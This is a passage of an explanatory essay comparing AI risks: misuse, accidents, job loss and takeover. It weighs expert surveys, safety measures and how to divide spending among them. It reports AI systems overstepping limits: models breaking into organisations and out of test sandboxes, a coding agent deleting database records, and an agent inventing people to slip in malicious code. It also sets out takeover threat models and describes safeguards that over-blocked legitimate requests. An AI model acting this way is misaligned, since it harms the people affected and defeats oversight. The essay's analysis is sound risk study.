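The scale puts very different harms at the same level, which matters most for comparisons with job loss. PPC Land quotes a panellist who pointed out that if 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lost a year's work, the damage would exceed $1 million, where the middle level of harm begins. By the same arithmetic, two million such workers losing a year's pay would count as a catastrophe, the same level as human extinction. That would be a serious shock, but far less bad than extinction. The panel's estimates of 11% for inequality and unemployment and 9% for misalignment,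 both with mitigation, therefore don't show that unemployment is the greater danger.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest, for instance, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

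Vasco Grilo raised another difficulty in a comment on the forum post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), asking how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes, not just AI. Criminals and hostile states were doing enormous damage online before they had AI. Someone who expects a $100 billion cyberattack by 2030 even without AI might still attribute it to AI because the attackers will probably use it. Their estimate would then be much higher than the risk AI had added.

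### Where would a takeover go?

The top category, dangerous capabilities, covers AI systems that can deceive people, hack computers, help design weapons or spread copies of themselves. The harm could come from misuse by malicious people, loss of control over misaligned systems, or accidents, and the 21.5% figure does not separate the three.

Experts also used the narrower categories loosely. One expert rating dangerous capabilities counted deaths from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, though soldiers use drones deliberately and the study had a separate category for weapons. Another explained a rating for misalignment by citing a coding agent that had deleted part of a company's database, and imagined the same thing happening to American air passenger records. Many people would call that an accident. The same expert also imagined an AI system running laboratory experiments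 and creating a virus that killed everyone.

The figure of about 17% for misalignment is not the probability of an AI takeover, which the study did not estimate separately. Some of the 17% covers expensive accidents, and some of the panel's fear of takeover is probably in the figure for dangerous capabilities.

One disaster could also belong to several categories. In an interview with Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, study co-author Peter Slattery called competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Suppose a company racing its competitors releases a misaligned model, which then shuts down power grids. Experts might count that disaster under competitive dynamics, misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

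For the same reason, the figures for different risks can't be added up. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%, because the chance of avoiding all 18 would be at most 0.9^18, or about 0.15. If the experts had the same few disasters in mind for every risk, it might be little more than 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined risk, and they warn against inferring it from the separate figures.

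### Do the averages describe anyone's view?

An average of 17% could mean that nearly everyone on the panel put the chance at about one in six, or that 78 out of 100 people said 5% and the other 22 said 60%. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for misalignment and other risks with no past cases to go by.

An average of the experts' answers on misalignment is of little use because their views of AI differ so much. Some thought misalignment implausible with today's kind of AI because these systems don't have goals of their own. Others expected that by 2030 models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, enough to mount a sustained attack on critical infrastructure.

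The panel may also have been more worried than AI experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and people rarely spend years studying a danger they think negligible. Saeri and colleagues also note research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of predicting events. Any such bias probably raised the figures for weapons and inequality as well as misalignment, so it casts more doubt on the overall level of alarm than on the ranking. It would distort the ranking only if specialists in some fields were more alarmist than those in others.

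One question avoids part of this problem because it went to the whole panel. Respondents could choose up to three risks from the full list that concerned them most over the five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%, and PPC Land reports 18% for misalignment. Misuse therefore still ranked above misalignment when misalignment specialists had less influence on the result.

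### What worries AI researchers most?

The much-quoted 3% comes from a survey by University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes it as the largest international survey of AI researchers to date, covering industry, universities and government in more than 90 countries. The team asked researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words.

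In April 2026, Elizabeth Gibney reported in *Nature* ("AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?") that existential risk was the chief concern of 3% of the researchers surveyed, compared with 11% for malicious use and 7% for job loss. Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) concluded that public debate was "badly miscalibrated". The post's title is wrong, because researchers were asked what worried them most, not whether they worried about extinction.

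A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and a 95% chance that it will lead to more fraud. If asked for their greatest worry, they might well say fraud, since it is nearly certain and already happening. Another researcher might think extinction has only a 1% chance and still name it, because nothing could be worse. If every researcher were like the first, nobody in the survey would name extinction as their chief worry, even though they all thought it had a 10% chance of happening.

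The same figures would make job loss look unimportant too, because 93% of researchers didn't name it. If no researcher was counted twice, the three concerns together account for only 21% of researchers, and the rest named something else. An open question spreads answers across many topics, so a small share for one topic is weak evidence that researchers dismiss it.

The researchers answered in their own words, so their answers also have to be sorted into categories. An answer about terrorists engineering a pandemic could count as either malicious use or existential risk, and one about losing control of AI might count as existential risk only if the researcher mentioned extinction.

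Another survey, of 111 AI experts, examined why experts disagree about AI risk. It found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though many had heard little about the arguments. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those least familiar with such ideas were the least worried. This could be because the arguments persuade people who learn them, or because people who are already worried seek them out.

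The London survey's answers are also getting old. Karanam was writing in October 2025, so the researchers answered before the model break-ins of summer 2026 and Coxon's resignation. The Delphi panel finished before those events too, and nobody seems to have repeated either study.

### Forecasts of extinction and takeover

The best-known survey that asked researchers for a probability dates from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that progress in AI would lead to extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median estimate was 5%. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures.

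Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers thought the results leaned towards alarm. The results deserved scrutiny because some of AI Impacts' money came from organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI. But the funding doesn't explain the answers, and the wording of the questions may be a bigger problem. When AI Impacts asked other participants about extinction caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%. It shouldn't be higher than the estimate for extinction from AI overall, which includes loss of control among other causes. Mentioning the cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

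Estimates depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists typically gave AI about a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave it less than 0.4%. The Harvard audience that heard Soares speak in March 2026 gave a median estimate of 50% before the talk and 70% after it. They answered almost the same question as the AI researchers had in 2023, but were also asked to assume that AI companies proceeded "largely unimpeded".

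Superforecasters' good record on other subjects is a reason to take their low figures seriously, but they and other forecasters have often underestimated AI. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters expected. People who misjudge the pace of AI by that much may also misjudge its dangers.

In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, said that if people build superintelligence before they can align it more reliably, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", Axios reported. In that case, he thinks "most people could die". He gave no date and didn't estimate how likely people were to build superintelligence. In November 2026, Forbes Australia's "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell..." quoted him as seeing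 "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

| Who and when | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI kills more than about 800 million people | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| Delphi panel, autumn 2025 | Misalignment causes over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | About 17% (mean) |
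| Harvard audience, March 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 50%, then 70% (medians) |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years | "High risk" |

Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than the 2023 survey's, though the numbers are broadly similar, because he counted only deaths within ten years, while the surveyed researchers had no time limit and could also count outcomes in which people survived but lost power. The Delphi panel's figure is roughly 50 times the highest estimate from the tournament. Some of that gap comes from the choice of experts, and some from the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, which required about 800 times as many deaths and ignored financial losses.

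All of these figures are judgments rather than measurements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes the remark that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling". Axios adds that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can mean enormous uncertainty, whereas the public takes it as a safety warning. If Hubinger's 10% mostly expresses uncertainty, it is not necessarily twice as worrying as someone else's 5%.

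### How the question changes the ranking

The table groups the results roughly by the report's categories, using weapons and cyberattacks to measure misuse, and misalignment to measure loss of control. The last row uses existential risk instead of misalignment, although some existential risk comes from misuse.

| Question | Misuse | Loss of control | Economic disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 21.0% | About 17% | Above 11% |
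| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with mitigation | 12% | 9% | 11% |
| Share of the panel choosing it among three top concerns | 26.8% | 18% | No more than 21.6% |
| Share of AI researchers naming it as their chief worry | 11% | 3% | 7% |

Misuse comes first in every row of the table, as it did when Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose between people using AI for harm and AI acting on its own. Its lead over loss of control in the two rows on catastrophe is too small to be sure of, but the table gives little support for putting takeover far ahead of misuse over the next few years. Either loss of control or economic disruption comes second, depending on the question. Accidents don't appear in the table, but the panel thought them less likely than misuse to cause a catastrophe if governments and companies take precautions. The threshold for a catastrophe, a million deaths or $100 billion, leaves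 out most of the ways a faulty medical system or a driverless car does harm.

Experts might rank the risks differently over a longer horizon. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, as Axios noted, and many people who put takeover first are worried about systems that don't exist yet. Someone could consistently rank misuse first until 2030 and takeover first until 2050. Saeri and colleagues considered asking about the next 10 to 15 years but decided that the answers would be much more uncertain and not clearly more useful. A longer horizon would have helped with this dispute, because none of these surveys asked the same experts whether misuse or takeover was more likely to cause human extinction.

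## Do measures against one risk help or hinder work on the others?

How experts rank AI risks matters most when each risk needs a separate remedy. If the same spending protects a power grid from criminals, a faulty AI agent and a model that has escaped control, the grid's operator doesn't need to know which is most likely. Several of the main safety measures work this way, though they do little for people who lose their jobs to AI. Other measures reduce one risk by making another worse.

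### Measures that reduce several risks

**Protecting weights.** Anyone who copies the file that holds a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it or switch it off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a thief is in much the same position as the model's designers and can retrain it to drop its refusals. The file is worth stealing because leading models cost $100 million or more to train. Good security may not be enough, since the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches.

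To protect a model's weights, a developer can let fewer employees handle them, require two people to approve any transfer, and cap how much data leaves its servers. A cap that stops a spy from sending the weights out also stops the model from sending them, so it reduces misuse and closes one route to loss of control. Other routes remain, because a model can attack outside systems over the internet without moving its weights, as models did in the break-ins of 2026.

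Testing a model before release can reduce misuse, loss of control and accidents, but each risk needs its own tests. Testers need to check whether the model can help someone build a weapon, whether it follows its instructions when it could break them, and whether it gives correct medical advice. A good result on one is weak evidence about the other two. Shah and colleagues expect testing to work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones.

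Tests can miss failures that appear only in use. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software looked accurate in its developer's checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Tests can also cause harm. Claude models broke into real organisations while testers were measuring their hacking ability, so a precaution against misuse led to what some people would call a loss of control.

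Incident reporting by one organisation lets others look for the same problem, as Anthropic did after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. This works for a new kind of fraud or a faulty medical device as well as for a model that ignores its limits. But reports come after the event, so they help against takeover only if near misses happen first.

Some defences work whatever the cause of the harm. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records, and has staff who can work without computers, can keep treating patients after a ransomware attack, a bad software update or an AI agent's mistake. A grid operator can divide its network so that a failure in one part doesn't spread. Fixing a software flaw stops both criminals and runaway models from exploiting it. People can fund such defences without first settling whether the break-ins of 2026 were accidents or losses of control.

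Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, warn that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing computer systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws in them.

| Measure | Misuse | Accidents | Economic disruption | Loss of control |
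|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Keeps thieves from stripping out safeguards | No effect | No effect | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself out |
| Testing before release | Finds dangerous abilities | Finds some errors | Little effect | Finds some models that exceed their instructions |
| Incident reporting | Warns others of new attacks | Warns others of faults | Little effect | Warns others of near misses |
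| Better defences | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Protects banks and payments, but not jobs | Limits the damage unless the system outmatches its defenders |

The organisations that must pay for these measures do not always benefit from them. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought that AI users and the public were most vulnerable to AI risks, but that developers and governments were most responsible for reducing them. A developer that guards its weights protects its own property, whereas a hospital has to buy defences against models that somebody else built. Companies may therefore protect weights better than society protects hospitals, even if the hospitals' defences would prevent more harm.

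### Why job loss needs its own remedies

An employer can use a model to replace a worker even if the model has never been stolen, has passed every test and has never caused an incident. Shah and colleagues say that harms with no single AI system at fault often need solutions tailored to each case, and their strategy focuses on misuse and misalignment.

Some safety measures could speed up job losses. Employers hesitate to hand work to a system that makes serious errors, so testing that removes those errors gives them one less reason to keep staff. Success against accidents can therefore increase the need for help with retraining and lost income, though this is a poor argument for unreliable software. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

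Slowing competition between AI developers might help with all four risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes "risk amplifiers" that make every category of risk more likely and more severe, and a race between developers is probably one of them. A company afraid of losing its lead has less time for security and testing, and a faster race leaves workers and governments less time to adjust. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think that measures against racing could reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse.

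### One model in two forms

Restricting access to a powerful model keeps it from criminals, but also from people who would use it to defend themselves. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by releasing one underlying model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

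Fable's safeguards block requests to write code that exploits a software flaw, requests to probe a system for weaknesses, and most requests for biology research. A less capable Claude model answers instead, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

The benefit to defenders is large. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 known software flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as much in its scans as the previous version had. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Defenders without access to Mythos may leave those bugs unfixed, although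 attackers without access are also less likely to find them.

The safeguards have also blocked legitimate work. In June, Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set them cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Two months later it cut the biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before. If that's right, more than half of the earlier model's blocks did not improve safety.

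Anthropic has been widening access too. In June, it released Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, through a project with the US government. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later described efforts to help more teams. Unvetted business customers can now use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for flaws.

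This largely answers the complaint that restrictions deprive defenders of useful tools, but not the one about power. A private company still decides who counts as a legitimate researcher, and its decisions could determine whether a small security firm or laboratory succeeds. The reply is that someone has to make these decisions to keep criminals out. A government or an independent body could do the vetting instead, but that would transfer power from Anthropic to whoever replaced it.

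The safeguards are also aimed almost entirely at misuse. They filter what users ask for, so they offer little protection against a model that exceeds its instructions. Mythos 5, which published malicious software during a test, came with the same two-form arrangement. Anthropic had to improve the model's behavior separately, and Pogorelec reports that version 5.2 is less likely to break out of its test environment.

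### Publishing the weights

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. These "open-weight" models spread power more widely, because no company can cut off a user or raise the price. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records elsewhere, and independent researchers can examine how it works.

Publishing a model's weights gives criminals the same freedom. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, it is the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, because users can reverse the safety training with a small amount of further training. A developer that later discovers a dangerous ability can't recall the copies. The effect on loss of control is harder to judge, because more researchers can look for misalignment in an open model, but anyone can also run one without supervision.

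Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, restricting one company's model delays misuse until others catch up. People who favour restriction can reply that the delay is still worthwhile if defenders use it to fix flaws that the next open model will be able to find. A developer could also withhold the weights during that time and publish them afterwards. This compromise suits software better than biology, because nobody can patch the human body against a new virus.

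### Should a model do what it is told?

A model that obeys every instruction is easy to correct, because it won't resist when its developer tells it to stop or changes its goals. But it will also obey somebody who wants to build a weapon.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the problem in terms of whom a model is aligned with. If it serves only its operators, nothing in its goals protects everyone else from them. They also distinguish static alignment, where the model's goals match the operators' now but may not if the operators change their minds, from dynamic alignment, where the model's goals change whenever the operators' do. This makes the dynamically aligned model easier to correct, but also more useful in a long criminal plan that needs revising.

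Companies already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a harmless model should refuse to help with a weapon. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this training helps counter misuse, but users keep finding ways around it. The training methods can also be used for other purposes. They quote the team that developed one such method, constitutional AI, as admitting that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

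A partial solution is to treat instructions to stop differently from instructions to act. A model could accept every order to shut down or be retrained, but refuse to help with an attack. That would preserve most of the benefit of obedience against loss of control without making the model help any user who plans an attack. It works only if the right people control the retraining, because a thief with the weights, a malicious employee or the company's own leaders could train the refusals away. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that people with a near-monopoly on obedient, superhuman AI could take control of humanity themselves.

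Their argument concerns future AI that is better than people at virtually every intellectual task, and they don't claim that the conflict is inescapable. For example, an AI system could in principle protect the interests of everyone it affects. They also recommend limiting what a system can do, whatever its goals, along with better defences against users' tricks and, above all, good governance. Because these measures don't make a model more obedient, they needn't make it more useful to a criminal.

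### What a pause would delay

A pause in training more powerful models would slow all four risks. Criminals, employers, hospitals and people worried about takeover would all have to work with existing systems for longer. A pause is one of the few safety measures that would also give workers more time to adjust.

A pause wouldn't withdraw the models already in use, though. Fraud with today's tools would continue, and so would any job losses those tools cause, because many employers are still learning what the tools can do. If only the more careful developers paused, the others would gain on them, a fear held by the researchers Coxon described.

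Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars despite evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. If Waymo's figure of 85% fewer serious crashes is right, keeping them off the road would lead to more deaths. But a pause in training the largest models wouldn't take cars that already work off the road, so their objection applies better to limits on using AI than to limits on building it.

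Medicine is a harder case for supporters of a pause, because more capable models might discover treatments sooner. They can reply that humanity would still benefit from a delayed cure but couldn't recover from extinction, though the delay would still harm patients who die before the cure arrives. Kapoor and colleagues point out that clinical trials may hold up new drugs more than discovery does. If so, a pause would delay fewer cures than it seems to, and even without more powerful AI, faster trials would save some patients who would otherwise die waiting.

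### How a defence caused an outage

In October 2026, developers and users of PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, had to deal with sweeping security flaws that AI had helped find. Officials urged organisations to install the fixes quickly. On 17 November, an internal network that the National Security Agency uses for classified communications went down.

The agency said the outage happened during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" and that this had happened at the NSA, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Several sources gave the same explanation in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The network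 seemed to be working again by 20 November, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

So a defence against misuse caused an accident. AI contributed by finding flaws faster than people could safely fix them, but no AI system attacked the agency or malfunctioned there. *AI May Be Breaking Everything* (Gil, 2026) quotes a congressional official who said that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

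Patching more slowly is also dangerous, because once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then look for systems that still have it. Testing the fix on a few machines first catches some failures but leaves the other machines exposed in the meantime. In Starks (2026), *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, Representative Jim Himes conceded that faster patching might cause more outages but called the pace vital. He is probably right about the NSA, since a three-day outage does less damage than a foreign spy reading the network. Faster patching could be the wrong choice for a hospital, where an outage can kill someone within hours.

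Money would ease this conflict. With spare systems, an organisation can install a fix on one while another keeps working, and with more staff it can test more fixes. But the Trump administration has cut the personnel and budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American organisations defend their networks. Starks reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told a House committee that new technology let CISA manage despite the cuts, but didn't say which technology.

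### Is resilience the neglected defence?

Kapoor and colleagues expect that some people will misuse AI and that it will sometimes fail, and they want society to prepare for both. They favour a "broad portfolio of defenses", in which aligning AI models is only one part, and they call resilience the most neglected part.

*AI as Normal Technology* gives a longer argument for this view. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it comes from a shop or a fraudster, because the harm depends on facts outside the conversation. Email filters and banks have access to more of those facts, so they are better placed to stop the fraud. These defences also work against criminals who use a stolen or open-weight model, which no developer's safeguards can reach.

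Resilience may be less neglected than it was. Woollaston (2026) reported in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that OpenAI's foundation has promised $25 billion to help society withstand the effects of AI. That is 125 times what ten American philanthropies pledged in 2023 for work on AI's present harms. But the $25 billion is only a commitment, and the cuts at CISA and the warning from Pendleton and colleagues suggest that the defences are still weak. Kapoor and colleagues also have a stake in their claim, because they made it while launching a research organisation that will work on resilience.

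The main objection is that resilience may fail against a system that outmatches its defenders. In the argument Swoboda and colleagues set out, a superintelligent system could probably anticipate attempts to stop it, exploit flaws nobody else knew about and manipulate the people in its way. Once it had turned against human interests, regaining control would be virtually impossible. Measures such as a hospital's backup generator would not help in that situation. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and argues that alignment and governance are urgent.

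Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that capability alone would let a system overcome every institution and physical limit. Simple defences have worked so far. When an agent in AISI's tests invented people to help get malicious code into a real software project, a human reviewer rejected the code. But that agent was far from superintelligent, and one better at deception might have succeeded.

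How much resilience helps against an AI takeover depends largely on whether the defenders have AI that they can trust and that is nearly as capable as the attacking system, which would then have to beat other machines as well as people. If the defenders' AI shares the attacker's misalignment, perhaps because the same company trained both, it may not defend anyone. Resilience against the most capable systems therefore depends on progress in alignment and can't replace it. Resilience could still help earlier, because some critics of takeover scenarios argue that people will have many chances to intervene before AI becomes that powerful, and good monitoring and incident reporting make it more likely that someone will notice a problem in time to intervene.

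In its broadest sense, resilience covers all four risks, including job loss, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to study disruption in labour markets. Vaccines, spare transformers and unemployment insurance all make a society more resilient to AI, but a vaccine stockpile doesn't replace an unemployed translator's income, and a finance ministry has to pay for each measure separately.

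## How should limited effort be divided among the risks?

When no single measure covers two risks, someone has to choose which to prioritize. A common starting point is expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose an AI-assisted attack has a 20% chance of killing one million people, and takeover has a 0.5% chance of killing all eight billion. The expected loss is 200,000 deaths from the attack and 40 million from takeover. Takeover is 40 times less likely in this example, but its expected loss is 200 times larger. The attack would have the larger expected loss only if the probability of takeover were below 1 in 40,000.

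Job losses and deaths can be added together if each life is given a dollar value. At the roughly $10 million per life that American agencies use, 200,000 expected deaths are equivalent to $2 trillion, which is what 40 million workers earning $50,000 a year would lose in a year without pay.

### How far can anyone trust the sum?

The result depends heavily on the small probability, which is the number people know least about. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) runs its model with a 75% and then a 25% chance of catastrophe. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes a chance of extinction between 0% and 2%. These figures cover different outcomes and periods, but the gap is still very large. If everyone died in a catastrophe, a 1% chance would mean 80 million expected deaths and a 75% chance would mean six billion. Experience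 won't narrow that range quickly, because nobody can check such a forecast against a series of past cases.

Multiplying probability by harm also lets speculative threats outrank certain ones, even without the infinite harm of Pascal's wager. Anyone can make up a threat with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. Its 8,000 expected deaths would put it ahead of a disaster certain to kill 5,000 people. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price replies that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. That would screen out made-up threats, but it can't settle the probability when experts disagree this much.

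### What would the money achieve?

Jones, an economist at Stanford, avoids some of these problems by counting only people already alive and by asking how well the money would work. The starting point is COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones then estimates how much a society should spend on reducing the risk, relative to what it consumes:

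effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 0.01 means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones also ran a fuller model ten million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. In the main version of the model, it was 15.8% of GDP, but fell to zero if spending was five times less effective. **Someone can therefore accept that extinction is a real risk and still have a good reason not to fund work on it**, if they think the work won't help.

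*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches the more alarming conclusion that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a risk of about 1%. But the calculation compares a risky future with one in which these payments guarantee a good outcome, so it shows how much safety would be worth without showing whether anyone knows how to achieve it.

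Neither result supports giving takeover priority over misuse. The risk in Jones's model includes both a superintelligence acting on its own and people using AI to design a virus.

### Why the bigger risk may not deserve the next dollar

The first people to work on a problem usually take the most promising projects, so each extra dollar tends to achieve less than the one before. In a simple model, the next unit of money is worth *w*/*x*, where *w* is the importance of the risk and *x* is the money it already receives. Suppose loss of control is three times as important as misuse, and 100 units of money must be divided between them.

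| Already spent on loss of control | Already spent on misuse | Next unit on loss of control | Next unit on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 3/50 = 0.06 | 1/50 = 0.02 |
| 75 | 25 | 3/75 = 0.04 | 1/25 = 0.04 |
| 90 | 10 | 3/90 = 0.033 | 1/10 = 0.1 |

The best split is 75 units for loss of control and 25 for misuse, because moving a unit in either direction would then lose more than it gained. If loss of control already has 90 of the 100 units, the next unit would do three times as much good if spent on misuse instead, so money should move to misuse even though it is the smaller risk.

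Smaller risks still get very little effort if the estimates are very lopsided. If takeover really were 200 times as important as the attack in the first example, it should get 99.5 of the 100 units. But *w* has to reflect how much a unit of effort reduces a risk as well as how large the risk is, so a huge risk that nobody can reduce has a *w* of zero. The formula also fails for projects that need a minimum sum, such as a vaccine factory that can't produce anything until it is finished. And nobody has published figures for what each AI risk already receives, so *x* is unknown too.

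*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a well-known spending limit from computer security to AI agents. Under broad assumptions, an organisation should spend no more than about 37% of its expected loss on protection, because the last weaknesses cost the most to remove. A hospital that expects to lose $1 million to faulty or hijacked agents should therefore spend no more than about $370,000 on preventing those losses. The rule suits losses that an organisation can estimate and survive, so it is a poor guide to takeover.

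Dealing with the worst danger first can also be a mistake when the remedies are very expensive. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) imagine two disasters, each certain to halve future consumption and each preventable for 35% of consumption. It is best to prevent only one, because someone who has already given up 35% feels any further sacrifice more sharply. A simple cost-benefit comparison would favor preventing both, since preventing either one is worth 40%. In another example, with three disasters, the best choice is to prevent the two smaller ones and leave the largest.

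This matters only for projects that are large compared with the whole economy. A foundation choosing its next grant can ignore it, but a government that took Jones's 8% seriously would have to account for it.

Extinction risks interact differently. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of killing everyone. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and removing the other then raises it to 100%. Preventing an engineered pandemic is therefore worth more if people also prevent AI takeover, and vice versa.

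### The case for putting loss of control first

Yudkowsky and Christiano are among those most worried about takeover, and the main reason for putting it first is that it could be permanent. Swoboda and colleagues argue that if superintelligent AI is an existential threat, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. Airlines became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers fixed the cause, but nobody could do that after a disaster that killed everyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also distinguishes a catastrophe that might affect a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery from an existential one that would not. A permanent loss of control would also end people's ability to deal with every other problem.

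This is a strong argument for putting irreversible risks first, but some of those, such as an engineered pandemic, are forms of misuse.

Another reason is the number of people who could be affected. Jones's main estimate leaves out everyone not yet born. Including as many future people as are alive today raises the best amount to spend from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Philosophers such as Toby Ord point out that trillions of people might live in the future, and counting them would raise the figure further. Critics usually reply that the larger the imagined population, the more the conclusion depends on a probability nobody can check.

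There may also be little time to prepare. Christiano sees a high risk of takeover within three years, and research can't always go faster because it has more money. In Jones's model, a shorter deadline changes yearly spending less than one might expect:

| Years until the danger arrives | Best spending per year | Risk that remains, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP | 0.78% |
| 10 | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
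| 20 | 10.2% of GDP | 0.62% |

If society has only five years, it spends slightly more each year but ends up less safe because it has fewer years in which to spend. This supports starting early, provided the money can do some good.

The best reply comes from Richards and colleagues, who argue that there will be warnings. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres. To do without people, it would need to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. People could intervene at each of those steps, so most of the effort can wait until the danger is closer.

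Swoboda and colleagues think this works only for checkpoints that come before superintelligence exists, because a superintelligent system could earn money on financial markets and persuade or trick people into building what it needed. If they are right, an automated economy would come too late to serve as a warning. But they assume abilities that no system has yet shown, so the disagreement is about how capable such an AI would be.

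### The case for putting present harms first

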